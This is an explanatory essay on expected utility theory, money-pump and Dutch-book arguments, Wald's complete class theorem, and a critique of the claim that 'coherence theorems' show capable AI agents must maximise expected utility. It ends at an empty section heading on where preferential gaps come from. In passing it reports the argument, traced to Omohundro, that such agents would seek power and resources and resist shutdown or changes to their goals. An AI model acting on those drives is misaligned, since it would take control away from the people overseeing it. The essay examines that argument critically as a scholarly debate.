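# Coherence theorems and incomplete preferences: do they show that capable agents maximise expected utility?

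## Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent that follows it gives every possible result a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent weights the utility of each result by its probability, adds these up, and chooses the option with the highest total. The idea began with gambling. According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, Pascal and Fermat discussed in 1654 how a gambler might maximise expected money, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, partly because a given sum matters less to someone who already has a lot. The modern theory goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

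More recently, writers on the risks of advanced AI have used the theory to predict that sufficiently capable AI agents will act as expected utility maximisers, because agents that do not will throw away things they value. Whether the mathematics supports this prediction depends on a few definitions and on the exact content of one theorem.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described fully enough for the purpose. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. "Getting the job" is therefore not a final outcome for someone who also cares about the salary.

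A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes, and the theory treats such a compound lottery as identical to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Ordinary decisions can also involve lotteries. In an example from Thoma, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat for a year and thinks the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy. That person faces a 50/50 lottery between a year afloat without storm damage and a year afloat with it.

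A preference compares two options. The basic relation is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Two other relations are defined in terms of it.

- Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A.
- Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A. The two options tie.

The definitions allow an agent to weakly prefer neither option to the other. Such an agent has a preferential gap. Unlike a tie, a preferential gap remains after some small improvements to one of the options.

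A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome. If there are finitely many outcomes and an agent can rank them from best to worst, with ties allowed but no unranked pairs or cycles, it is easy to find numbers that match the ranking. These numbers represent only the order. For an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 300, 2 and 1. Order alone is not enough for working out averages, so von Neumann and Morgenstern also considered the agent's preferences over lotteries.

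### The four axioms and the theorem

The expected utility of a lottery L that gives outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU(L) = p₁ · u(O₁) + p₂ · u(O₂) + … + pₙ · u(Oₙ).

The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem gives four conditions, called axioms, under which an agent's preferences match the ranking of lotteries by this sum. Below, A, B and C can be any lotteries, and pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1−p of C.

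- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Someone choosing between a career in law and a career in music prefers law, prefers music, or ranks them exactly level.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Independence: A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
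- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 give pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. Someone who crosses the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill accepts a minute chance of death for a small gain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the street example to answer people who feel that no chance of death, however small, could be worth taking for $10.

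The theorem applies to all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique up to scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives another function that meets this condition, and no other kind of change does.

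The axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including the many that the agent will never meet. The probabilities in these lotteries are given, so the theorem does not explain where an agent gets its beliefs. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives probabilities and utilities together, from a longer list of axioms that also includes completeness.

*On expected utility* (Carlsmith, 2022) sketches the proof informally. It starts with a best outcome and a worst one. For any outcome X, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between X for sure and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1−p of the worst. The utility of X is defined as p. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent to replacing X in any lottery with its matching gamble. Replacing every outcome this way reduces each lottery to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome rather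 than the worst, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

This proof relies on completeness at the start, where it requires a probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between X and the gamble. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, an agent with a preferential gap might go from preferring X, through a range where it has no preference, to preferring the gamble, without being indifferent at any point. Then no single number can serve as the utility of X.

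Completeness is also the axiom whose plausibility depends most on what a preference is. Some economists equate preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, and on that view any agent that always picks something has complete preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. On this view, an agent can pick an option without judging it at least as good as the alternative.

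### A worked example

Let A be a week's holiday, B a weekend away and C staying at home. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for sure and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.7, because the gamble has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That one answer settles how the agent ranks every lottery over the three outcomes. Take lottery L, with a 0.5 chance of A, 0.2 of B and 0.3 of C, and lottery M, with a 0.1 chance of A, 0.8 of B and 0.1 of C:

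EU(L) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.64

EU(M) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.66

The agent narrowly prefers M, even though L offers five times the chance of the full week. If we replace each weekend with its matching gamble, as in the proof, L gives a 0.64 chance of the full week and M gives a 0.66 chance.

M still ranks above L if we change the scale by multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 20. A, B and C then get 30, 27 and 20, so L scores 26.4 and M scores 26.6. On both scales, B lies 70 per cent of the way up from C to A. But u(B) = 0.7 does not mean that the weekend is 70 per cent as good as the week, since the ratio on the new scale is 90 per cent.

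Changing that position can change the agent's choice. If an agent ranked the outcomes in the same order but its point of indifference for the weekend was 0.5, L would have an expected utility of 0.6 and M 0.5, so the agent would choose L.

### Dominated strategies and the money pump

A strategy specifies what an agent will do at every choice it might face. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump is a series of choices that leaves an agent with something it prefers less than what it could have kept for free. Arguments that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms usually rely on money pumps. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gave an early argument of this kind against intransitive preferences.

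Gustafsson illustrates the simplest case with a job offer in 1955 that has three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because A carries more prestige for slightly less money, and B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. No utility function can represent this cycle, since it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

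The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. They prefer each new contract to the one it replaces, but they end up with A again and are $60 poorer, and the dean can then offer the same trades again. Accepting all three trades is a dominated strategy, since refusing them all yields the same contract and saves the money.

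The fees, though small, have to be possible. Gustafsson thinks they are, because an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up at least a little to get it. Gustafsson calls an option A made slightly worse in this way a souring, written A−. An option made slightly better is a sweetening, written A+.

This form of the pump works only against a short-sighted agent. A candidate who knows that exactly three offers are coming can reason backwards from the last. If they held B, they would pay to move to A, so taking the second trade would leave them with A and a $60 loss, which is worse than stopping at C. They therefore buy C, refuse the next trade, and end up with something they prefer to the original contract even after paying the fee. Gustafsson accepts this reply and finds the simple pump unconvincing, because a fair test requires the agent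 to know the whole set-up in advance. But Gustafsson argues that a rearranged series of offers makes even an agent with foresight pay at the first step if their preferences are cyclic.

Another way to escape the argument is to redescribe the outcomes. If "A at the start" and "A after three trades" are different outcomes, the candidate did not trade in a circle and may have got exactly what they wanted. Thoma points out that such relabelling can remove any cycle, so transitivity would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore limits relabelling with a rule that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. With this rule, the argument rests on a prior view about which differences a rational agent may care about.

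### Representation, norm and prediction

The VNM theorem supports only the weakest reading of "agents maximise expected utility", which is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function represents them. This mathematical result is undisputed, but it does not imply that the agent calculates expected utilities or has anything like a utility function inside it. Carlsmith stresses that defenders of the theory usually claim only that ideally rational agents act like expected utility maximisers. Some theorists treat utility as a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire, while others, including Savage, treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. The theorem does not establish which view is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also warns that someone whom an expected utility formula describes fits other descriptions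 too, on which they have different beliefs and do not maximise expected utility.

The normative claim is that a rational agent ought to have preferences of this kind. One traditional defence appeals to the long run, because over many independent repetitions of a gamble the average result is very likely to be close to the expected one. This gives little support for maximising expected utility in choices that come only once. Carlsmith's example is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand. If each life counts equally, the gamble has the higher expected utility, but it will probably save nobody. The axioms are a better foundation because they also apply to single choices, but each axiom then needs a defence. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and an argument for continuity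 that falls just short of being one. Many philosophers, however, deny that rationality requires completeness.

One can easily move from the theorem to the norm without noticing. *VNM Theorem*, a reference page by abramdemski on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, states the theorem as a result about which preferences are representable, then restates it in brackets as a result about "rational decision making". The restatement assumes that the axioms are requirements of rationality.

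The predictive claim is that agents of some kind will have preferences that satisfy the axioms. For human beings this is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it largely by testing the axioms themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains. In many real situations people do not choose as the theory predicts. Even if rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, they may fail to do so. The prediction could also be true if rationality did not require this, for example because training or competition had eliminated every agent that violated the axioms.

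The argument about AI predicts that capable agents will have preferences that some utility function represents, whatever goes on inside them. The VNM theorem does not establish this on its own. If an agent breaks one of the axioms, the theorem implies only that no utility function represents the agent's preferences, and it contains nothing about losses, trades or capability. The argument therefore needs a further premise to explain why becoming more capable would push an agent towards satisfying the axioms. The usual explanation appeals to losses like the one the candidate suffers in the dean's office.

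## The coherence argument and the theorems cited for it

### From vulnerabilities to "coherence theorems"

The idea that losses will push AI systems towards maximising expected utility goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could improve itself. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro asked why such a system should end up resembling the rational agent of economics, whatever its original design. Existing theorems started from axioms, and it is hard to argue that an AI which developed in some complicated way will obey a particular list of them. Omohundro thought it more convincing to show that breaking the axioms leads to losses.

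Omohundro defines a vulnerability as anything that makes a system use up resources with no benefit from its own point of view. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro remembers a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this habit only in a species that had evolved around shiny bumpers. A self-improving system, by contrast, could look for its vulnerabilities in advance and would have a reason to remove each one it found. Omohundro concludes that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its preferences and a separate probability distribution for its beliefs.

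The mathematics is in an appendix to Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

In the 2007 talk, Omohundro presented the link between axioms and losses as a reworking of the economists' results. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), which accompanied a later talk, makes the link part of the expected utility theorem itself, presenting the theorem as showing that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation. Even critics accepted this version. *AI prediction case study 5*, for example, a LessWrong post that faults Omohundro's argument on other grounds, describes the von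 Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem as a proof that agents that don't maximise expected utility can be exploited.

The best-known statement of the idea is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He works through small cases in which inconsistent choices waste something. In one, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades.

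In another case, someone gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. If we offer them 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in return for one apple, they value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accept it, so they lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky uses these cases to introduce "a large family of coherence theorems", all of which connect avoiding self-defeating behaviour with having consistent probabilities and utilities. He concedes in a footnote that the cases are only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not theorems themselves. He names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument that an agent must weight utilities by probabilities, but admits he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

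### The argument in premises

Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring a "surprisingly simple argument" about how advanced AI will behave. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, set it out in a form that is easier to test. His version runs roughly as follows.

1. There are theorems which state that, unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
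2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

Writers who use the argument usually add that such agents will look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

Most earlier criticism concerned the second premise or these added claims. Critics argued, for instance, that an agent might never meet the situations in which it would lose, or that consistency might require too much computation. Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but replies that humans could not spot the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, so it would still look consistent to us.

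Thornley instead denies the first premise, that for every agent that does not maximise expected utility, there is at least one possible situation in which it would follow a dominated strategy. This is a modest claim in one respect, since the agent may never face such a situation in practice. But it has to hold for every kind of non-maximiser, and an agent that violates any one of the VNM axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. A theorem that proved the premise would therefore have to show that violating any of the axioms, including completeness, would lead the agent to follow a dominated strategy in some possible situation.

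The VNM theorem does not show this, because it contains nothing about dominated strategies. But defenders of the argument have complained that critics consider only this theorem. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that the VNM theorem assumes too much, but thought most objectors did not know about the other theorems, such as Savage's and Wald's.

### Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey

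Savage's theorem, unlike the VNM theorem, covers an agent that must judge for itself how likely events are. The agent chooses between acts, and an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows must think rain more likely. Savage uses comparisons like this to construct a probability distribution, and then a utility function, such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the act has higher expected utility.

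Savage's completeness axiom requires the agent to rank every pair of acts, and any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. Carlsmith gives the example of an act that yields a sunny day at the park if it rains all day everywhere. The agent must rank this impossible prospect against every other act.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided such acts by making propositions the objects of preference. An action is then a proposition of the form "I do X". Their theorem also assumes a complete and transitive ranking, along with a less familiar axiom called impartiality. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, A and B. To test whether it thinks them equally probable, we can take a third proposition C, incompatible with both and ranked higher or lower than them, and ask whether the agent is also indifferent between "A or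 C" and "B or C". Impartiality requires the answer to be the same whichever such C we use. Carlsmith quotes Jeffrey as saying that the axiom is there "because we need it". The theorem yields a probability function and a utility function, although in general the preferences do not single out one probability function.

Both results are representation theorems, like the VNM theorem. They identify the preferences that an expected utility formula can describe. An agent with a preferential gap violates their axioms, so no such formula describes its preferences. The theorems don't show whether the gap would ever cause the agent to lose anything.

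### Cox's theorem and Dutch books

Two other results on the usual lists are about beliefs. The physicist Richard Cox assumed that an agent gives each proposition a real number for its plausibility. He also assumed that the plausibility of "B and C" depends only on the plausibility of B and of C given B, and that the plausibility of "not B" depends only on that of B. These relations must be monotonic, so that "not B" becomes less plausible as B becomes more plausible. Cox concluded that the numbers can be converted into ordinary probabilities and back. Carlsmith reports problems with several published versions of the theorem, including the original, though an extra assumption may fix them.

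Even in a repaired version, Cox's theorem involves neither preferences nor dominated strategies. It also assumes something like completeness for beliefs, because if every proposition's plausibility is a real number, then for any two propositions, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. In the standard set-up, the agent names a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, and must buy or sell at that price. In an example adapted from Carlsmith, an agent prices tickets on two election candidates at 30 cents each, and a joint ticket that pays if either of them wins at 70 cents. A bookmaker buys the two single tickets from the agent for 60 cents in total and sells it the joint ticket for 70. If either candidate wins,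 the agent receives $1 and pays out $1, and if neither wins, no ticket pays. The agent loses 10 cents in every case, because its price for the joint ticket is not the sum of its prices for the single tickets, as the rules of probability require.

A related argument supports conditionalisation, the rule that after learning E, an agent's probability for H should equal its earlier probability for H given E. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain, and 0.7 to a match being called off if it rains. But the agent also plans to lower the second probability to 0.5 once it sees rain. A bookmaker who knows this plan can proceed as follows.

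- The agent pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the match is off, with a refund if it does not rain.
- The agent pays 6 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if it rains.
- If it rains, the bookmaker buys back the match ticket at the agent's new price of 50 cents.

The agent considers each of these deals fair. If it rains, the agent loses 20 cents on the match ticket and gains 4 cents on the other, so it loses 16 cents overall. If it stays dry, the agent loses 6 cents overall.

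Refusing every bet would have been better in all cases, so the agent has followed a dominated strategy. But this shows only that its beliefs should obey the laws of probability and that it should update them by conditionalisation. As Thornley points out, these requirements do not constrain preferences. Someone who meets them can still have a preferential gap between a career in law and a career in music.

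The demand for a single fair price is also a substantial assumption. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking what sort of "crazy bookie" would buy and sell at exactly the same price, and treats the set-up as shorthand for a longer argument. A more cautious agent might buy the ticket for 30 cents or less, sell it for 40 cents or more, and have no preference about trading at prices in between. Carlsmith worries that fair prices use money as a stand-in for utility, and so assume much of expected utility theory from the start.

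### Wald's complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, is the strongest candidate for a coherence theorem. According to the theorem, agents that avoid dominated strategies act as expected utility maximisers.

An agent does not know which of several states is actual. It may make an observation that bears on this, and it needs a decision rule that specifies an action for each possible observation. The rule can randomise, for example by flipping a coin to choose between two actions. Each rule yields an expected utility in each state, so we can represent the rule as a list of these expected utilities. One rule dominates another if it yields at least as much in every state and more in at least one.

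A prior is a probability distribution over the states. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, the theorem is that a rule is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

#### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, nothing to observe, and three actions. Action A yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, written (10, 0). Action B yields (0, 10) and action C yields (4, 4).

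Neither A nor B dominates C, since each does worse than C in one of the states. But the agent could flip a fair coin to choose between A and B. In each state, this mixture is equally likely to yield 10 or 0, so its expected utilities are (5, 5). The mixture is better than C in both states, so it dominates C.

C also fails to maximise expected utility, whatever the prior. If the first state has probability p, the expected utility is 10p for A, 10(1 − p) for B and 4 for C. The higher of the first two is always at least 5.

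If C yielded (6, 6) instead, it would be undominated, because the two numbers for any mixture of A and B add up to 10 and so can't both be at least 6. C would then also maximise expected utility for every p from 0.4 to 0.6.

#### Why an undominated rule has a prior

The general proof is geometric. Each rule is a point on a graph with one axis for each state. By mixing two rules, the agent can reach any point on the line between them, so the available rules form a convex shape, one with no dents or holes.

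Now take an undominated rule. The points that would dominate it lie above it, to its right, or both, and none of them is available. A straight line through the rule's own point therefore separates the available rules from the dominating points. (With more than two states, a flat surface does the same job.) The line has an equation of the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = c,

where x₁ and x₂ are the utilities in the two states, and every available rule has a total of at most c. Neither weight can be negative. If w₁ were negative, a point far enough to the right would have a total below c, although it dominates the rule and so belongs on the other side of the line. If we divide both weights by their sum, they add up to 1 and we can treat them as probabilities. For this prior, no available rule has a higher expected utility than the one we started with.

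Carlsmith illustrates this with a farmer who cares only about apples. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a strange farm, planting apples yields no apples and planting carrots yields five apples. The undominated rules lie on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 5), which has the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 10. Dividing the weights 1 and 2 by their sum gives a prior of 1/3 for the normal farm and 2/3 for the strange one. Under this prior, both ways of planting have an expected yield of 10/3 apples, so every mixture of them maximises expected utility.

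#### When the prior has to be positive

The proof in the other direction is shorter, but it requires a prior that gives every state positive probability. Suppose a rule maximises expected utility for such a prior, but another rule dominates it. The other rule does better in at least one state and no worse in the rest, so its expected utility is higher, which contradicts the assumption. This reasoning fails if the prior gives a state probability zero. For an agent certain of the first state, (10, 0) and (10, 5) tie for the highest expected utility, even though the second dominates the first.

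However, the geometric argument guarantees only that the weights are not negative. Carlsmith mentions, without settling the matter, a possible counterexample in which an undominated rule maximises expected utility only for a prior that gives some state zero probability. No such case exists when there are finitely many states, observations and actions. The available rules then form a shape with flat sides and corners, and if the separating line at an undominated point gives one state zero weight, we can tilt it slightly to make both weights positive.

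With infinitely many actions, the edge of the shape can be curved, and then the problem can occur. Suppose the agent can choose any angle θ from 0 to 90 degrees and gets cos θ in the first state and sin θ in the second. An angle of 0 yields (1, 0), which is undominated because no other angle yields as much as 1 in the first state. But choosing 0 maximises expected utility only if the agent is certain of the first state. If the second state has any positive probability, a slightly larger angle has a higher expected utility.

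#### What the theorem takes as given

Every step of the proof uses numerical utilities. Suppose that in one of the states, one action leads to a career in law and another to a career in music, and the agent has a preferential gap between the two careers. Numbers cannot represent this gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Thornley points out that without numbers, a rule does not correspond to a point on the graph, so there is no separating line and therefore no prior. So the theorem does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

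The theorem also presupposes expected utility in a less obvious way. In the example with three actions, the coin flip beats C only if an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth more than a certain 4. The theorem assumes this by valuing the chance at its average, 5. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with (10, 0) or (0, 10), and neither of these beats (4, 4) in both states. An agent that preferred a certain 4 to the coin flip would have no reason to regard C as a mistake. The utilities must therefore be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities from the start. As Carlsmith notes, the theorem is about not throwing away expected utility. It extends expected utility from known chances to unknown states, but it cannot justify the theory to someone who does not already accept it for coin flips.

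The theorem also doesn't require agents to act on the probabilities they have. Suppose Carlsmith's farmer is 99 per cent sure that the farm is normal. Planting apples has an expected yield of 9.9 apples, and planting carrots 0.05. Yet planting carrots is undominated, since nothing else does as well on the strange farm. The theorem guarantees only that some prior would justify planting carrots, and any prior that gives the strange farm a probability of at least 2/3 would justify it.

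The requirement to avoid dominated rules may also be too easy to meet. Carlsmith imagines a state in which gods are watching and will reward the agent enormously for stabbing a pencil into its eye. If the agent cannot rule this state out, the stabbing is undominated. With a rich enough set of states, almost any behaviour is undominated.

### Omohundro's two errors

So none of these theorems establishes the first premise. Omohundro's 2007 paper, which Thornley takes to be the original source of the claim, tries to prove it directly with a version of the VNM theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley finds two errors in the derivation.

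More seriously, Omohundro ignores completeness. The example of the driver who circles the San Francisco Bay shows, at most, that an agent should not have circular preferences. Omohundro assumes that preferences without circles are transitive, and that transitive preferences rank every option. Both steps fail once we allow preferential gaps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Its preferences contain no circle, yet they are not transitive.

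Now suppose another agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has a gap between B and each of them. These preferences are transitive, but no utility function matches them. The function would have to give A a higher number than A−, but it would also have to give B the same number as both, because the agent has no preference between B and either of them. A derivation that considers only circular preferences does not show that either agent will lose anything.

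The other error is to ignore continuity. For choices with known probabilities, Omohundro gives a brief argument and describes it as a simpler variant of one Green published in 1987. But according to Thornley, Green's argument assumes every VNM axiom except independence, so it cannot support continuity, and Green claims to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. Continuity rules out some preferences. For example, an agent might always prefer the lottery that saves more lives in expectation and consider money only to break ties. No single real-valued utility function represents this agent's preferences, because no amount of money can make up for even the smallest loss in expected lives.

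The first error alone defeats the proof. If agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, then an agent can avoid them without being an expected utility maximiser, whether or not continuity holds.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Much of the long LessWrong discussion of Thornley's post was about its title. The user habryka called the title "just straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems exist and plainly have something to do with coherence. He compared it to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining ranked votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and it would be strange to deny that this theorem exists because its assumptions may not fully hold in practice. Another commenter proposed a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem is any proof that agents who follow certain principles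 will have a certain property.

This part of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Thornley never denied that the VNM theorem or Wald's theorem is true, and was happy for people to use the term loosely. But the argument fails on either definition. If a coherence theorem must show that every non-maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies, none of the cited theorems qualifies, and the first premise is false. If the term also covers the VNM theorem, coherence theorems exist, but the conclusion about advanced AI does not follow from them.

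Habryka also suspected that Thornley was attacking a position nobody held. He doubted that any of the writers Thornley cites would deny that a powerful AI could violate the axioms over some trivial matter that never came up. Thornley replied that he was targeting the weaker claim that every non-maximiser would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The quotations in the post's appendix support Thornley. The AI researcher Katja Grace, for example, writes that agents who do not maximise expected utility will make strictly worse choices by their own lights, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". This is the weaker claim that Thornley targets, and the theorems do not prove it.

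The substantive disagreement is about completeness. Habryka considered it a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system without complete preferences, and another commenter offered three examples.

- A system might find it too expensive to work out a preference between every pair of options.
- It might learn to imitate human values, which have gaps of their own.
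- Its designers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, so that it took the default option whatever trade-offs it faced there.

These are sketches, and the last could equally describe a system that strictly prefers the default. But they show why we cannot take completeness for granted when predicting what an AI will be like.

Other replies tried to derive completeness from behaviour alone. The commenter Lucius argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so if an agent's choices fit a utility function, any gaps in its internal preferences do not matter. Thornley answered that the coherence argument is supposed to predict how agents will change, which requires saying what their preferences are about. As with the job contracts, an agent that pays to trade in a circle has a reason to stop if it cares about the goods, but perhaps not if it cares about the sequence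 of trades. Once we have settled what an agent cares about, we can also tell from its behaviour whether its preferences have gaps.

In the comments on Thornley's post, Yudkowsky offered an argument to supply the missing theorem. If an agent has no preference between two goods, it will let a trader swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. Yudkowsky argued that this pump and the familiar one against circular preferences together establish the completeness and transitivity that Wald's theorem requires, and so yield a coherence theorem.

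As it stands, the proposal has a gap, because Wald's theorem requires utilities that an agent can average across a coin flip, not just a complete and transitive ranking. To have such utilities, the agent must also satisfy independence and continuity, or something close to them. Thornley objected to an earlier step. An agent with incomplete preferences may be willing to make each swap when considered separately, but its preferences don't require it to make them all. If it refuses to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, the trader cannot complete the pump.

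Yudkowsky replied that a rock also avoids dominated strategies, since it has no preferences to frustrate. He asked for an example of an agent that steers the future effectively, does not act as an expected utility maximiser and still wastes nothing. Thornley denied that the rock was a fair comparison. We can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. Thornley's agent prefers A to A− and will act on that preference, but has a gap between B and each of them. None of the cited theorems establishes whether such an agent can always protect itself from losses, or what it would have to give up to do so.

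## Incomplete preferences: what they are and how they handle risk

### The sweetening test

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. They may be indifferent, or they may have a preferential gap. Thornley uses this example to show that we can tell which by making one option slightly better. If we add a dollar to the egg and the person now prefers it to the album, they were indifferent. If they still prefer neither, they have a preferential gap. By contrast, someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, because adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it.

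The test assumes that the person's preferences are transitive. They prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so if they were indifferent between the egg and the album, they would also prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. If they don't, they were not indifferent between the egg and the album.

A preferential gap can disappear if one option improves enough. The same person might well choose the egg if it came with a million dollars. Hare (2010) calls the typical pattern insensitivity to mild sweetening in *Take the sugar*. Someone has no preference between A and B, prefers the slightly improved A+ to A and B+ to B, and still has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+.

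### Choosing without preferring

An agent can have a gap between two options even when it has to choose one of them. Suppose we repeatedly offer an agent the egg or the album. If it always takes the egg, it seems to prefer the egg. If its choices vary, it may be indifferent, but as Thornley points out, it may instead have a gap. To find out which, we need to see what it does when we sweeten one of the options. How an agent with a gap responds depends on how it makes up its mind, and there are at least three possibilities.

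The agent might choose at random between the egg and the album. It would still do so after we added a dollar to the egg, whereas an indifferent agent would then take the egg and the dollar every time.

People do choose inconsistently. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people often answer differently when they face the same choice repeatedly, even when their tastes have not changed. They accept that this could be random noise around complete preferences, and put more weight on systematic reversals. In one study, 104 people chose between cleaning up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and cleaning it partially for $250,000, and 48 per cent chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12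 per cent gave figures that implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people's preferences are incomplete, but they define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over time and under irrelevant changes in presentation. The beach study's results are also consistent with people having preferences that are always complete but change with the question.

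The agent might instead keep what it has unless it can get something it strictly prefers. An agent with the egg would then refuse to swap it for the album, even with a dollar added, and an agent that started with the album would refuse the egg plus a dollar. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, mentions that the economist Michael Mandler has used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo. A dislike of trading could produce the same refusals, but a dislike strong enough to outweigh a dollar would also make the agent refuse to swap the egg for the same egg plus a dollar.

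Finally, a gap might mean only that both choices are permissible. The agent's preferences then don't fully determine its behaviour, so we also need to know its rule for choosing. For example, the agent might take whichever option is listed first, and an observer who never changed the order would wrongly conclude that it had a strict preference. The rule also affects whether a series of trades could leave the agent worse off.

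### Where gaps might come from

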